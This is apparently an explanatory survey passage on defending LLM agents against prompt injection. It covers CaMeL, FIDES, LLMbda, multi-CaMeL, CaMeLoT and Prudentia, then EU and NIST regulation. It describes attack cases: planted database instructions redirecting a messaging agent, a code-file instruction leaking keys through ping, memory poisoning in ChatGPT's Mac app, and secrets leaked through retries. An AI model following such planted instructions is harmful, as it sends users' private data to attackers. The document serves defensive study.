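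The other leak comes from retries. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL can have the privileged model generate another, but the interpreter does not track the loop that does this. Whether a program was blocked can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker who can cause repeated attempts could recover the whole secret.

FIDES is designed to track the direct movement of data, but not what an observer could infer from the order of tool calls, their timing or the size of network packets. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive for practical agents.

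Garby and colleagues instead designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and wrote its interpreter in the proof system Lean. Their machine-checked theorem covers every program in the language, including programs a model writes while the agent is running. Under this theorem, hidden inputs cannot change the probabilities of what an observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. That exception resembles the weakness that caused Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's two programs to fail when combined, so the theorem does not establish what happens when separate agents run side by side.

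Their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies on, partly because its programs are allowed to "endorse" untrusted data, or declare it trusted. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, this attack fails, but so do some legitimate tasks, and the completion rate with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

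### Three secure agents in an insecure system

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several CaMeL agents remain secure when they work together. An orchestrator delegated work to one agent that could search a database and another that could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to Julie on Slack, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

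The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans correctly and treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the orchestrator inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model followed the planted instruction and added an email to its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this weakness is general if users can ask agents to pass the results of one tool to another. Whenever an agent has a tool that returns untrusted data, a user's request can turn that data into an instruction. If the agent has a subordinate agent, the user can ask it to put the data in the subordinate's instructions. If it has only a superior, the user can ask the superior to call it twice and include the first answer in the second request.

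The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into instructions and variables. The receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The labels are sent with the variables, much as the TNI required labels to keep their meaning across a network.

In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is misleadingly reassuring because the proof shows that separately protected agents always leave an opening, and a benchmark measures only how often its own attacks exploit it.

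On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These tests did not use CaMeL's data policies, which had greatly reduced its completion rate in Garby and colleagues' tests.

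Multi-CaMeL also inherits the gaps in CaMeL's label tracking, so an instruction could depend on untrusted data without the interpreter detecting it. The security argument covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy. Securing agents that communicate as equals or pass information in loops remains an open problem.

### Checking a whole plan

CaMeL's policies examine only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of its possible states and uses a model checker, a program that searches every path through the map for violations of a rule. For an agent that defends computer networks, one rule might be

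AG(isolated → approved),

where AG means "in every state on every path". The agent may then disconnect a computer only with approval from the incident response team. Rules can also require something to happen eventually, such as the closing of every incident ticket. If the model checker finds a violation, the agent receives a description of it and can rewrite the program.

CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe programs because it assumes a loop could repeat any number of times. It also checks only one program at a time. In the earlier example, where individually harmless steps destroyed a document, the user made the requests separately, so checking the program for each request would probably not have prevented the loss.

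### Writing the rules and approving exceptions

Enforcement is only as good as the policy being enforced. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's tasks change with each conversation, so it may need a different policy each time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating a user's wishes into precise rules as an unsolved research problem.

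Mistakes in fixed policies can also be serious. The coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not for `ping`, which tests a network connection. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them to an attacker by including them in the address that `ping` looked up. A reference monitor that enforced this policy perfectly would have allowed the leak.

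Developers often have agents ask the user for approval in uncertain cases, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the approvals that different agents needed on AgentDojo. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across all the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19.

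They also built a successor to FIDES called Prudentia, which tells the model the policies so that it can plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals, compared with about 37 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73% compared with 76%).

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, one approval can replace ten. But a hurried user who endorses a hostile email approves everything in it. The experiments assumed that people would recognise and reject harmful actions, so they measured how often agents interrupt users, not how well users decide.

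An agent can cause harm without breaking any access rule. A hostile email could make the quarantined model return an empty or false summary, which the interpreter would deliver to the right person. The agent that booked a hot tub session for a pregnant client would also pass these checks if it was allowed to make bookings.

### The TDI's conditions applied to an agent

These designs resemble the TDI's unprivileged database, which could not break the operating system's rules even if its code was flawed. The operating system would be the lower layer, and the interpreter, the policies and the software that labels incoming data would form the upper layer. The upper layer's subjects would be the programs that the privileged model writes, and its objects would be the labelled values and tools. Both models would remain outside both layers.

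The assessments in this table are inferences from the published designs, not the results of a formal evaluation.

| TDI condition | Does the design meet it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each layer has its own subjects and objects | Mostly | An email is both a file on the mail server and a value in the interpreter, so the two sets of permissions must agree. |
| Some layer enforces every rule | Only for rules about tools and data | No layer can enforce a rule that summaries must be accurate. |
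| Each layer contains its trusted subjects | Depends on the policy | Some policies rely on the privileged model's judgement. |
| Dependencies do not form a circle | Yes, if people set the policy in advance | A model that revises the policy during a task could create a circle. |
| Each layer has protected domains | Only with suitable isolation | The agent's tools must not be able to alter the interpreter, policies or labels. |
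| Lower layers support a full reference monitor | Only if every action must pass through the interpreter | A tool that the agent can reach by another route escapes the checks. |

The condition on trusted subjects causes the most difficulty, as it did for databases. If a policy forbids sending data to anyone who is not on a list of permitted readers, the privileged model can plan badly without breaking the rule. But other policies allow an action because the decision came from a trusted context. Kolluri and colleagues note that CaMeL and FIDES both assume the planning model is trustworthy, so if that model invents a wrong address, the address counts as trusted.

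Under such a policy, the model is a trusted subject outside the enforcing layer. Moving the model inside the layer would satisfy this condition, but evaluators could no longer analyse the layer completely. LLMbda has the same problem when a model decides which data to endorse.

A model that wrote new policy rules after reading untrusted data could create a circular dependency. The policy would be correct only if nobody had deceived the model, but preventing that deception would require a correct policy.

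An attack on ChatGPT's Mac app shows why isolation matters. Instructions on a hostile web page could enter the app's long-term memory, which the app treated as trusted in later conversations. The app then sent those conversations to the attacker.

Even if a design meets all six conditions, its interpreter still has to work. CaMeL's interpreter has known gaps. LLMbda's has a proof, but developers must still label incoming data correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

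Evaluators could therefore assess an interpreter once, if it enforces a strict policy on who may read data, and reuse the result with different models. They would still have to test how well each model does its work. If the policy depends on the model's judgement of what the user wants, they have to assess the model and the enforcement together.

### Who is responsible for the whole agent?

With smart cards, a second team judges the finished product. The EU's AI Act instead divides legal duties between the provider of a general-purpose model and the provider of the system built on it. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate legal category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so both sets of rules apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) agrees that existing rules address agents'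 risks in principle, but argues that applying them needs dedicated analysis.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, model providers must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also manage risks, including those from the model's use in agents.

The system's provider must avoid prohibited practices such as harmful manipulation. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. High-risk systems will have to meet further safety requirements from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on their type.

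CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a model's provider and an agent's provider can be different companies, and that Commission guidance from July 2025 limits the cases in which a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. So when HubSpot adds a scaffold to an OpenAI model, OpenAI would normally be responsible for the model and HubSpot for the agent. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* warns that a model provider's compliance does not cover another company's agent.

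The Act therefore makes someone responsible for the finished agent. But its strictest requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which may not include an ordinary email assistant. The duty to share information is also looser than the reporting rules for smart-card chips.

In mid-2026, the Commission described its thinking on agents as preliminary. Its AI Office had by then invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

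The US standards agency NIST has started to develop voluntary standards for AI agents. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the aim that agents act securely for their users and work with one another. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

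The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that NIST asked for comments on securing agents by 9 March 2026 and on a paper about identity by 2 April. NIST also planned listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI, including in finance. These consultations were an early stage of standard-setting and did not create a scheme for rating agents or their parts.

Work on protocols could matter most for assessing parts separately. Multi-CaMeL keeps instructions separate from untrusted data because all its agents use the same interpreter rules. Agents from different companies could maintain that separation only if the companies agreed on how to label data and what the labels mean.
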